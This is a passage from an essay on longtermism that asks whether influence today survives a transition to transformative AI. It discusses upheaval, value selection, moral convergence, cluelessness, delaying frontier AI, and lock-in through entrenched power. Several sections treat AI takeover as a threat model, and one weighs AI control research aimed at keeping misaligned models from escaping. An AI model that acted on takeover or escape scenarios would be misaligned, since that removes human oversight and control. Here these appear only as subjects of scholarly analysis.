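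The change may also be slower than "upheaval" implies. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, looks at general purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which have many uses throughout the economy. These usually transformed economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power brought its economic gains only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. A slow transition gives institutions such as courts and churches time to adapt to changes that might break them if they came suddenly.

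AI may not follow this pattern. Garfinkel expects a period of unusually profound change if AI replaces human labour in most fields. The IMF considers AI likely to be a new method of invention as well as a new technology. Faster invention could shorten the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from steam.

### Selection for new values

Upheaval would erase earlier influence more or less at random, while selection would erase it systematically, because a new way of producing things may give an advantage to certain values regardless of what people believed before.

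In 1982 the archaeologist Ian Morris was on his first excavation in Greece when an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris explains both the answer and his own surprise at it with a theory of how human values have changed over twenty thousand years. In Morris's account, foragers tend to value equality and tolerate violence, farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence, and people whose societies run on fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. The old man's answer reflected the values of a farming society, which the students, who had the values of an industrial one, didn't share.

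Morris thinks that each way of capturing energy limits which kinds of society can succeed. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016), a review of the book, describes how this might work. Foragers who move around can't accumulate many possessions, and they can walk away from a would-be chief they dislike. Farmers have to stay with their fields and divide the work, which makes hierarchy easier to establish. The farming societies that coordinate best on a large scale defeat or outgrow the rest. Morris expects the values that people now hold dearest to stop being helpful fairly soon, and he thinks people will then abandon them.

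If the AI transition is another change of this kind, a campaign to improve public values today may have a surviving share near zero. A forager who persuaded neighbouring bands to share everything would not have helped the people who later lived under farming kingdoms. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, raises the same possibility about liberal values, which may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. That advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

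Ranalli accepts that selection happens but thinks Morris exaggerates how much it determines which values prevail. Warlike herders became the ruling classes of farming societies from Egypt to China, and their values differed from those of the farmers they ruled. Slavery was neither necessary to farming nor universal among farmers. Athens and Venice had fairly modern values long before anyone used fossil fuels on a large scale. Morris attributes this to the extra energy these cities gained through trade, while Ranalli attributes it to the way merchants organise a society. Ranalli also thinks values help cause material change, and that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment hastened the industrial conditions that later favoured it. If so, earlier values can influence the transition that later affects which of them survive.

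AI may also weaken selection itself. A human society's values affect how well it performs. An empire, for example, works less well if its subjects hate taking orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect values to constrain the behaviour of aligned AI systems much less. If a strict chain of command were the best way to achieve equality, a system whose final goal was equality could run one as well as a system that valued hierarchy. They add that selection requires competitors of roughly equal strength, so a dominant coalition would largely escape it.

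Selection also takes time. If a group starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and its resources grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it needs about 920 years to reach 99 per cent. If lock-in came a few decades after the transition, such a small advantage would have had little effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about patient savers, who could eventually own almost everything unless others make the major decisions first. But an economy that doubled every few months could produce much larger differences in growth. With an advantage of 50 percentage points a year, the group would reach 99 per cent in about 18 years.

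If selection did work that fast, it would weaken the bottleneck argument as well as the case for broad campaigns, because the values that developers give to AI systems would be no more likely to last than human values if those systems then had to compete.

### AI takeover

An AI takeover, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think is likely if alignment fails, would leave human laws, fortunes and customs without force. If the new rulers had no use for them, almost none of the influence of an animal welfare law, a university endowment or a democratic constitution would survive.

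But takeover is only a possibility, so it lowers the expected surviving share in proportion to its probability. Suppose an effect would otherwise keep 10 per cent of its strength through the transition. With a 30 per cent chance of a takeover that erases everything, it would keep 7 per cent in expectation. Even with a 99 per cent chance, it would keep 0.1 per cent, ten times the break-even share for an effect that normally fades at 1 per cent a year.

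People can also affect whether a takeover happens, and a takeover would not erase that influence. Someone who makes a takeover one percentage point less likely changes who controls the far future in one case out of a hundred, and does so by changing how the transition goes. The more likely and the more destructive a takeover would be, the closer the strong bottleneck claim comes to being true. This assumes that a future under human control would differ lastingly from one under AI control. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the usual sceptical argument about lasting influence does not justify work against AI takeover, although many longtermists prioritise that work.

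Some effects of earlier human choices might outlast a takeover. AI systems learn from human text and from training that people design, so two systems that escaped control could have different goals because their developers had trained them differently. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that a society run by AI systems could still reach a nearly ideal future if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. Even then, the earlier laws and institutions would be gone, and only work on the goals of AI systems could have contributed to the result.

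### Moral convergence

If everyone who reflects for long enough arrives at the same values, it hardly matters who holds power when the transition ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed something like this. On that view, even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, wanting it and bringing it about. The belief fits most naturally with moral realism, the view that some facts about value don't depend on what anyone thinks.

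The essay examines whether convergence would be widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power would find the right moral view and act on it. Convergence could erase earlier influence without being accurate, since everyone might come to hold the same mistaken view.

Almost everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, and people who expect convergence can cite this agreement as support. But these goods are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims can agree on them while resources are scarce. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want hospitals. With much better technology, the first might want to create beings that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in them.

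People also agree to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. The Church gave up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This kind of convergence preserves the influence of whoever is strong enough to apply the pressure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if each walks a hundred miles in a straight line in a random direction, they will be about 127 miles apart on average.

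The comparison gives a reason to doubt convergence, but it doesn't show that starting points matter. A walker's position after a hundred miles depends almost entirely on the direction of the walk, not on a ten-metre difference in where it began. Two societies could likewise reach very different values for reasons unrelated to what anyone did before the transition. Early influence would then only slightly shift the expected result.

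The essay's main argument covers what follows if moral realism is true and what follows if it is false. If realism is true, the correct moral view will probably strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to learn moral truths that would demand too much of them. Other philosophers think moral belief need not motivate anyone, so people may learn the truth without changing how they act.

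If there are no independent moral facts, people would converge only if their various ways of reflecting happened to lead to the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there were ten such questions, and the two had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten. With a 50 per cent chance on each question, that would fall to about one in a thousand.

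Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and plain mistakes in reasoning, but people may not want them to question their goals. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook. Wealth might make people more altruistic, because personal wants are usually easier to satisfy than the wish to improve the world. So far the very rich show little sign of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires' combined fortunes of around $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They put billionaires' philanthropy at about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

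These arguments are strong against the idea that nearly everyone will agree on exactly what the best future is, but weaker against partial convergence, which could still erase much of the earlier influence. If every reasonably thoughtful society ends up rejecting torture, a campaign against torture today has no effect on the distant future, although it may spare many people before then. Earlier influence would survive only on questions that thoughtful societies still disagree about.

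Trade could also make early differences matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people want something like an ideal version of ordinary life and use the Milky Way to build it, while a minority of utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants, so it no longer matters much which was stronger at the start. Early decisions could still affect whether such groups can bargain at all and whether they can use threats to extract concessions.

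Some people who work on AI alignment don't want today's moral opinions to determine the future. They think whoever first controls very powerful AI should use it to prevent catastrophe, then leave the question of what the future ought to be like to a process that allows for moral growth. If the first group did this properly, it wouldn't matter which group it was. They think it would be a tragedy for any society to make its current values permanent, as it would have been if the Romans had done so two thousand years ago.

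In *Better Futures*, MacAskill has a similar aim, which he calls "viatopia": a state from which society can guide itself towards nearly the best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Plausibly, existential risk would be very low in such a state, many moral views could flourish and many futures would remain possible. But reaching it would itself require lasting influence, because somebody has to choose the process and stop others from ending it early. People who care most about preventing suffering also face a hard choice, since a future that remains open could come to include torture.

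### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and of the two, only the Industrial Revolution left good written records. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk, Garfinkel asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well, with a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. He doubted that the man could have done much. A technology can be very important without giving anyone leverage over the future. Leverage requires an outcome that could go either way, is likely to last, and is foreseeably good or bad. The wheel, steel and electricity all changed the world, but it is hard to say what individuals could have done early on to make those changes better. Garfinkel also found few decisions that had stayed fixed for hundreds of years, apart from choices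 about the major religions.

The Englishman would first have had to notice what was happening. *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay on Yascha Mounk's website, claims that the Industrial Revolution was obvious once factories appeared in the north of England, because the spinning jenny and the steam engine were so clearly productive. That is easier to say with hindsight. If Crafts is right, steam's economic gains were still fifty years away in 1780. Even an observer who expected great disruption would not have known how to improve the outcome.

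Michael Aird's examples, from old religions and states to early campaigns for democracy and against slavery, suggest that the Englishman could have had a lasting influence without working on steam engines. He could have joined the campaign against the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. That campaign mattered more because Britain was the first country to industrialise. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, many countries gave up slave trading and slavery under British pressure, and much of that pressure's force came from industrial wealth.

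Garfinkel and Aird can both be right, because Garfinkel's Englishman is trying to steer industrialisation, while Aird's campaigners changed something that industrialisation then helped to spread. If they are, some influence reached the industrial world without changing how industrialisation went. That makes the Industrial Revolution a counterexample to a strong bottleneck claim about industrialisation, though it is still compatible with the weak claim.

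The case of the abolitionists also depends on whether Morris is right. If industrial societies were bound to reject slavery, the campaigners only brought its end forward by some decades, and most of their influence on the present has gone. Ranalli's point that farming societies never needed slavery is a reason to doubt that a new source of energy was enough to end it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the Industrial Revolution had happened in China. If so, the leading country's culture had an influence that selection didn't remove, but nobody can test this directly. Melissa Dell's results from Peru rely less on imagined history. If they hold up, a labour system that ended in 1812 still makes people poorer in the industrial age.

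One past transition is enough to refute the claim that a change of this size always erases earlier influence. But it can't show how much influence usually survives, because people remember the movements and institutions that lasted, which is the same selection bias that affects persistence studies. Two centuries are also far too short to show whether anything will last for a million years.

Even a complete history of the Industrial Revolution would provide evidence only about upheaval and selection, and almost none about the risks of takeover and convergence. Steam engines could not seize power from their owners, and factories still needed human workers. Nobody in the nineteenth century had AI advisers that could simulate millions of years of moral reflection.

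When a questioner suggested that AI was different because it is a machine for solving problems, Garfinkel partly agreed, saying that people might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But he did not expect that to happen soon, and he thought that if it took a thousand years, people today would have little control over how it went. He said this in 2018, and his argument for doubting our influence is weaker the sooner the handover comes.

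Readers of the talk pointed out two other differences. The first was that an AI accident might kill everyone, and that people can lower this risk through safety research and policy. The second was that a wheel has to be round to work well, but several very different kinds of AI might become powerful, and early choices could determine which of them does. Both differences suggest that people have more leverage over the AI transition than the Englishman had over industrialisation. An accident that killed everyone could also destroy influence that industrialisation would have spared.

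### What would still matter

The four processes can act together. Suppose a legal right would keep 37 per cent of its effect through the upheaval, and has a 50 per cent chance of escaping selection, a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, and a 60 per cent chance of concerning a question on which people would still disagree after reflection. If these are independent, and each failure erases the effect completely, the expected surviving share is about 8 per cent. For that share to fall to one in ten thousand, each process would have to remove 90 per cent of what the others left. The figures are guesses, but nothing in the historical or philosophical evidence supports 90 per cent for all four. A single process could do the same damage only if it were almost certain to happen and erased almost all of the effect.

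A high risk of takeover favours the bottleneck argument's strong claim, because work on the transition would then be almost the only work with lasting effects. Convergence would make it less important which country or company leads, and so reduce the value of much of the AI governance work that the argument supports. Selection would do the same unless someone first brought competition under control.

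| Process | What it would erase | Present actions that would still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Upheaval | Short-lived campaigns and appointments, and rules about activities that no longer exist | Building durable rights, courts and treaties; affecting who leads in AI |
| Selection | Values that put their holders at a disadvantage, including those of AI systems that have to compete | Preventing extinction; making treaties that limit competition; affecting which coalition becomes dominant, if one does |
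| AI takeover | Human laws, wealth and political power | Alignment research and other work that makes takeover less likely; influencing what AI systems want |
| Convergence | Differences on questions that reflection settles, and most of the importance of who holds power | Preventing extinction; preventing lock-in before people have had time to reflect; influencing questions that reflection leaves open |

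## Whether the direction of the surviving influence can be predicted

Influence that survives the transition may still make the future worse. A law that gives a government control over its AI companies might prevent a takeover by AI systems, or it might give a later dictator the means to rule forever. Anyone who wants to improve the far future therefore needs a reason to expect that their influence will do more good than harm. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that people have such a reason, and their doubts apply even if influence lasts as long as the bottleneck argument requires.

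### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of small actions do not die away. In her example, a man stops on his way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes when the two of them, and anyone they hold up, get to each place they go afterwards. Some of these people conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and affects which other children are born.

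Her point is compatible with washing out, which concerns the expected future. The actual future may differ more with every generation, even though nobody has reason to expect it to be better or worse. The good and bad differences also don't fully cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their sum will on average be about 80 times the size of a single effect, in one direction or the other. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the woman will have the better consequences overall.

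*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives a grimmer example. Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau, said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences. But Kühberger had no reason to expect them, and a boy he saved could equally have grown up to prevent a disaster.

Greaves thinks a reasonable person gives such mirror-image stories equal probability, so that together they add nothing to the expected value of the action. She calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red is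 a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are all the colours a book might be. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because people rely on one whenever they interpret a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

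Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children may increase the population, which could be good or bad for other people. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, and no plausible rule assigns a claim a probability of exactly 50 per cent whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

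In the two-rate model, simple cluelessness leaves the expected surviving share, q, unchanged because the unpredictable effects average out to zero, whereas complex cluelessness makes even the sign of q uncertain. Most attempts to influence the transition seem to involve complex cluelessness. For example, an export control on chips may help a country with good safeguards lead in AI, but it may also provoke a race that leaves no time for safeguards.

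### Imprecise probabilities

One response is to weigh the arguments as well as possible, settle on a probability and choose the action with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls this the "Naïve Response", because he thinks the evidence is often too poor to support any single probability. When it is, he represents a reasonable person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, known as a representor, which contains every way of assigning probabilities that the evidence leaves open.

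A person with many probability functions has many expected values for each action, and so needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen uses the maximality rule, under which one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function. An action is permissible if no alternative is better.

He applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which then saved a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish for a critically ill child. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts illustrative numbers on his case. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish 1. The far future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The probability of depletion is 30 per cent if the money goes to wishes, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if it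 goes to bednets, because of their effect on population.

The expected value of the wish is then 6, and that of the bednets is between −60 and 15. The bednets are better if they raise the probability of depletion by less than six percentage points. Some functions in the set assign a larger increase, so the maximality rule permits either donation. The difference between the two children is large and certain, but it doesn't change the verdict because the range for the future is much wider.

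Mogensen expects work on the far future, including work on AI risk, to face the same difficulty. Nobody can observe whether such work achieves its final aim, so he doubts that the rule will require anyone to do it. He admits that his argument rests largely on intuition and that he can't prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

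The maximality rule also has an awkward consequence, which the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out. Suppose an event's probability may be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so the rule permits people to refuse both, although taking both would guarantee them $5. People who follow the rule one decision at a time may therefore turn down a set of actions that is certain to do good.

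### Forecasting only as far as arrival

The bottleneck argument seems to avoid the difficulty of long-range prediction, because it requires forecasts only as far as the arrival of AI, perhaps fifteen years from now. People plan that far ahead when they train as doctors or build power stations.

The expected long-run gain from choosing action A over action B shows how far this helps. Let c stand for each way the transition might settle the future, and V(c) for the value of the future that follows:

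gain = Σ [P(c | A) − P(c | B)] × V(c)

The term in square brackets is how much the choice changes the probability of each settlement, which a short-range forecast can in principle supply. V(c) requires a different kind of knowledge, about which settlements lead to better futures. Even if a forecaster knew for certain that an export control would put the United States ahead of China in 2040, they would still need to know whether that would be better a million years later. The formula also requires a complete list of possible settlements, and the transition may bring some that nobody has thought of.

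Even short-range forecasts are difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI systems would do on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median forecast for 2026 was 14 per cent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one problem set. The experts apparently underestimated progress in a field they knew well, over a much shorter period than most people expect to pass before transformative AI.

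That result covers only one benchmark, which may not be a fair test of the forecast. It doesn't show that experts usually underestimate AI, or that they can't foresee what matters most for the bottleneck argument, such as which laws will be in force or which company will lead. If experts do tend to be too cautious, they can correct for that. Even a perfect record on such questions would have left V(c) unknown.

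DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, separates the two requirements. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good on balance, and implementation robustness if it would change the target that way without doing greater harm elsewhere. He thinks work on AI safety lacks both. For example, it is unclear to him whether human settlement of space would be better than settlement by misaligned AI, especially considering alien civilisations. Safety research could also make AI companies complacent, increasing the danger it was meant to reduce.

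DiGiovanni's larger concern is unawareness, the inability to conceive of many relevant possibilities. He groups these into a "catch-all" of every possible world that the known hypotheses don't cover. We can't assume that these unknown possibilities are as likely to favour one action as another, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They tend to notice the ones that interest them, that their friends discuss or that make their own projects look good, and nobody knows the overall direction of these biases.

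Even the known hypotheses are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 per cent of that territory. DiGiovanni therefore calculates a range of expected values from many ways of filling in the details, and calls one strategy better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every one of them.

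DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that it might lower the probability of permanent rule by rogue AI by as much as two percentage points or raise it by one. It might also raise the probability of permanent rule by benevolent humans by one point or lower it by half a point. The research is beneficial on some of these figures and harmful on others. DiGiovanni says he made the figures up, since his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the example only shows what follows if the ranges are that wide. Experiments showing that a control method reliably stopped models from escaping would be a reason to narrow the range for rogue AI, though not to become more certain about the value of each outcome.

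Kollin and colleagues make the same point about implementation. Even if people can judge the value of a lock-in event, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, their efforts to bring about a better one may backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon. Warnings about a catastrophe can also draw the attention of people who want to cause one.

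### When the surviving share may be negative

In the earlier example of the two-rate model, where AI arrives in year 15 and q is 0.1, the action's total influence is about 86,000 years. But the transition could instead partly reverse the effect, as when a dictator inherits a regulator that reformers set up to protect the public. If q is −0.05, the total is about −43,000 years.

If q is known only to lie between −0.05 and 0.1, the model doesn't establish whether the action is good. The 14 years of good the action does before arrival make little difference, because they outweigh the later harm only if q is above about −0.000016. Even with another 1,000 years' worth of benefit before arrival, the action's total value could still be anywhere from −42,000 to 87,000.

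Defenders of precise best guesses argue that the range can be reduced to a single estimate. If every value in it is equally likely, the average q is 0.025 and the expected total is about 21,500 years, so the action is worth taking. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that rational people settle on probabilities and act on them, in this case as in any other. She thinks the sceptic may be right, but she prefers to explore alternatives.

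A precise probability can be fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50 per cent, and further research won't change it. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players may also give each a 50 per cent chance of winning, but would change that figure after a minute's reading. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, links complex cluelessness to fragile beliefs like the one about the tennis players. On this view, someone can estimate q at 0.025 and expect further research to change the estimate a great deal, which is a good reason to do that research before spending large sums.

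Kollin and colleagues reject a related attempt to save precision, in which people assign exact probabilities to the probabilities they might adopt. They think it is close to incoherent to call one set of exact probabilities arbitrary and then demand a second. The model supports their objection. If the range ran from −0.1 to 0.05, equal probabilities would give an expected total of about −21,500 years. The result depends on the endpoints of the range, and nobody has evidence that fixes them.

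But suspending judgment has problems too. People have to do something with their money, and keeping it also has long-run effects of unknown direction. They also have to decide when they know too little to rely on a best guess. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, argues that it is unclear where to draw that line. DiGiovanni acknowledges some version of this problem but thinks people know too little to rely on a best guess when they try to promote the good of everyone for all time.

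DiGiovanni holds that to justify a preference, people need grounds to expect that an ideal thinker, who could take account of every consequence, would agree with them. Another reply, made in *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, is that they could have such grounds without evaluating the consequences themselves. A patient who can't evaluate a treatment may have good reason to trust a doctor's recommendation. But doctors earn trust because other people can check whether their patients recover, and nobody has a record of success over a million years, so a comparable adviser for the far future is hard to find.

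Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means leaving out the consequences that people are clueless about. In the bottom-up version, a person sets aside each beneficiary for whom the best option is unclear and decides based on the rest. In the top-down version, the person looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear and chooses what is best for them. Under this version, the bednets are the better choice because they are clearly better for the two children taken together, while the comparison for future generations is unclear.

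Bracketing would ignore all effects of the action in the two-rate model after the transition and count only the 14 years of good before it. Will Aldred's calculation about nuclear war also stopped at AI's arrival, but bracketing would stop there because the direction of later effects is unclear. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work on the far future.

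Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. People with such preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they began, so Kollin and colleagues designed a rule for sequences of choices to prevent this. They prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can fail to favour an option that does better overall in every possible state of the world.

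### Delaying frontier AI by a year

Delaying the most capable AI systems by a year would plausibly affect most of the conditions under which they arrive. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes slowing the intelligence explosion among the ways to keep humanity's options open. But each change from the delay could make the future better or worse.

| What the year changes | How it could help | How it could do harm |
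|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers have more time to find and fix faults | They may learn little without more capable systems to study |
| Who leads | Governments have time to agree on joint control | A country that ignores the delay may take the lead |
| Laws and institutions | More safeguards are in force at arrival | An emergency regulator may gain lasting control over AI |
| Computing power | Governments can set up ways to track advanced chips | Chip factories keep working, so progress is faster once the delay ends |
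| Other dangers | Countries can strengthen their defences against pandemics | People spend another year exposed to nuclear war without help from advanced AI |

Some of these effects are easy to estimate. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, delaying its arrival by a year lowers the chance that it arrives before the Illinois audits begin from about 28 per cent to about 11 per cent.

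Delaying another year also gives a nuclear war another year to break out first. Aldred assumes a 0.5 per cent chance of this each year, so the delay adds about half a percentage point of risk. If the chance of AI takeover is 30 per cent, the research done in that year only has to reduce it to 29.5 per cent to offset the added risk. People might recover from a nuclear war but probably not from a takeover, so this comparison favours the delay.

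The effect on who leads is harder to judge. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of a takeover from 30 to 28 per cent, but raises the chance that an authoritarian state dominates from 20 to 25 per cent. The delay is then good on balance only if a takeover would be more than 2.5 times as bad as domination by that state. That ratio cannot be determined by forecasting the next fifteen years, and reasonable people could put it at 1 or at 100.

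Specifying the terms of the delay could resolve some of this uncertainty. If only American companies have to stop, rivals gain a year on them. If every leading developer has to stop and inspectors can check that they do, the order of the leaders may barely change, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly about chips, regulators and what researchers do with the time. Asking whether delay is good in general therefore makes people look more clueless about its effects than they need to be. But a treaty that binds everyone is much harder to get, and a campaign for one may produce a weaker, one-sided delay instead.

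### Comparing one civilisation with another

Many longtermists think they can avoid most of these doubts by working only to prevent extinction and AI takeover. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* essay for Forethought argues that this position is unstable. If AI systems disempower or kill humanity, they will probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling this outcome bad for the long-run future requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think people can make that judgment but cannot tell whether lasting dominance by the United States would be better or worse than lasting dominance by China. In both cases, an event this century changes the quality of a civilisation that would exist either way.

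Extinction looks like an exception, because preventing it requires only the belief that some civilisation is better than none. But other intelligent species or aliens may eventually occupy the same region of space. Let H be the value of a future with humans, O the value of a replacement civilisation and r the probability that one appears. The long-run value of preventing extinction is:

H − r × O

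If replacement civilisations would be as good as humans on average and r is 75 per cent, preventing extinction is worth a quarter of H. This matches MacAskill's example, in which they reduce the value of preventing extinction by 75 per cent.

More troublingly, the formula implies that anyone who finds such comparisons impossible cannot predict whether even preventing extinction would make the long-run future better or worse. With r at 75 per cent, preventing extinction makes that future worse if the replacement civilisation would be more than a third better than the human one. If O could be anything from half of H to one and a half times H, the long-run effect of preventing extinction ranges from about 0.63 of H to −0.13 of H. Preventing extinction would still save the lives of everyone alive, which is reason enough to do it.

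MacAskill uses the parity to defend predictability. He suspects that most readers think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and argues that if they trust that judgment, they should also be willing to compare human futures. But the parity can equally support doubting both comparisons. DiGiovanni is unsure whether human settlement of space would be better than settlement by AI, and on his view we should expect to be unable to compare American and Chinese dominance. The argument shows that people can't consistently doubt every comparison except the one they favour, though it gives no reason to start from confidence rather than doubt.

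The parity is also inexact. A person can be sure that a horse is heavier than a dog without knowing which of two horses is heavier. Similarly, someone may reasonably think that AI systems with arbitrary goals would produce far less of value than any human society, yet have no idea which human society would do best. MacAskill considers the objection that human-directed futures resemble one another more than they resemble AI-directed ones, and answers that human futures probably still differ enormously in value. That makes the choice between them important, but people can't act on the difference unless they can tell which future is better.

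Some human futures may differ enough to compare. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would probably be worse than other outcomes, because people who seize such power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also wouldn't have to answer moral objections, and nobody else could trade with him to get part of what they value. The first reason draws on evidence about actual rulers. Together, the reasons make the direction of the difference easier to predict than in a choice between two countries, though they don't prove that every dictatorship would be worse than every alternative.

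### Keeping options open

Someone who can't tell which future is best might try to leave the decision to people who will know more. MacAskill writes in *Better Futures* that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for viatopia, which leaves the destination open and is meant to require much less knowledge than choosing a destination.

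A small example shows when waiting is better. Suppose society must choose between two permanent futures, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and nobody today can tell which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5. If later people would choose the better future 80 per cent of the time, waiting raises the expected value to 0.8. But if a dictator might seize power in the meantime and impose a worthless future, waiting is better only if the chance of that is below 37.5 per cent.

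The example assumes that later people choose well more often than chance. If they know more but care less about others, they may pick the better future only 40 per cent of the time, and waiting would then reduce expected value even if no dictator appeared. Keeping options open therefore still requires a prediction about direction, though a more modest one than a ranking of all possible futures. Some evidence supports this prediction, since people have often recognised and corrected moral mistakes such as slavery. But that evidence comes from societies where critics could speak and reformers could win power, so it supports keeping options open only if those conditions last through the transition.

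Measures meant to keep the future open could also help one group control it. A treaty that prevents any country from settling space before the others agree might preserve options, but whoever enforced it would have the kind of power that could close them. A delay in AI development might give people time to think, or it might give a group that already holds power time to secure it.

Some options are not worth keeping. If the people who will later decide seem likely to be cruel, a lasting ban on torture is worth more than their freedom to reconsider it. The ban would rule out very little that anyone might later have good reason to want.

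## When the opportunity closes and whether later ones follow

People can keep options open only until someone gains the power to close them. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that the decisive moment for influencing the long-run future could come even earlier, well before permanent lock-in becomes technically possible.

### How short-lived power could become permanent

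Suppose a world government forms in 2035 and can secure its power for only ten years. It uses those ten years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If the technology for permanent lock-in appears in 2065, this government will already have ruled for 30 years and will probably control the technology. Anyone who wanted a say in how the world used it would have to act before 2035. This is an example of MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", which he thinks is probably already achievable because AGI is likely to arrive within a few years or decades. The deadline for influence could therefore fall before transformative AI arrives.

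The first step towards lock-in may look harmless. A group might at first ensure only that it stays in power, and later start to make particular laws permanent. Or the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to much more extensive lock-in.

MacAskill expects rulers to have good reasons to take each further step. Rapid AI-driven invention could put biological weapons within many people's reach, and the surveillance used to guard against them would also protect the government. Giving up power could even seem reckless, since a democrat who leaves the future open risks a later fascist takeover, and a fascist has the same worry about democrats.

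The process can have very long-lasting effects even if it falls short of escape velocity. Suppose each period of rule is twice as long as the one before, but the risk of losing power stays at 10 per cent per period. The government will fall eventually, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years, because fewer than 17 periods fit into that time. If the risk is 30 per cent per period, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, its chance of surviving would be practically zero after two or three thousand years.

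The argument depends on whether the periods keep doubling. MacAskill mentions Belarus among the countries whose leaders have recently entrenched their power. Its president took office in 1994, long enough ago to cover the first two steps of 10 and 20 years, but that is weak evidence about the steps that would take centuries. The American constitution has lasted longer than the first four steps together, which total 150 years, but partly because people could amend it, and a ruler who wants to preserve particular aims can't rely on amendment.

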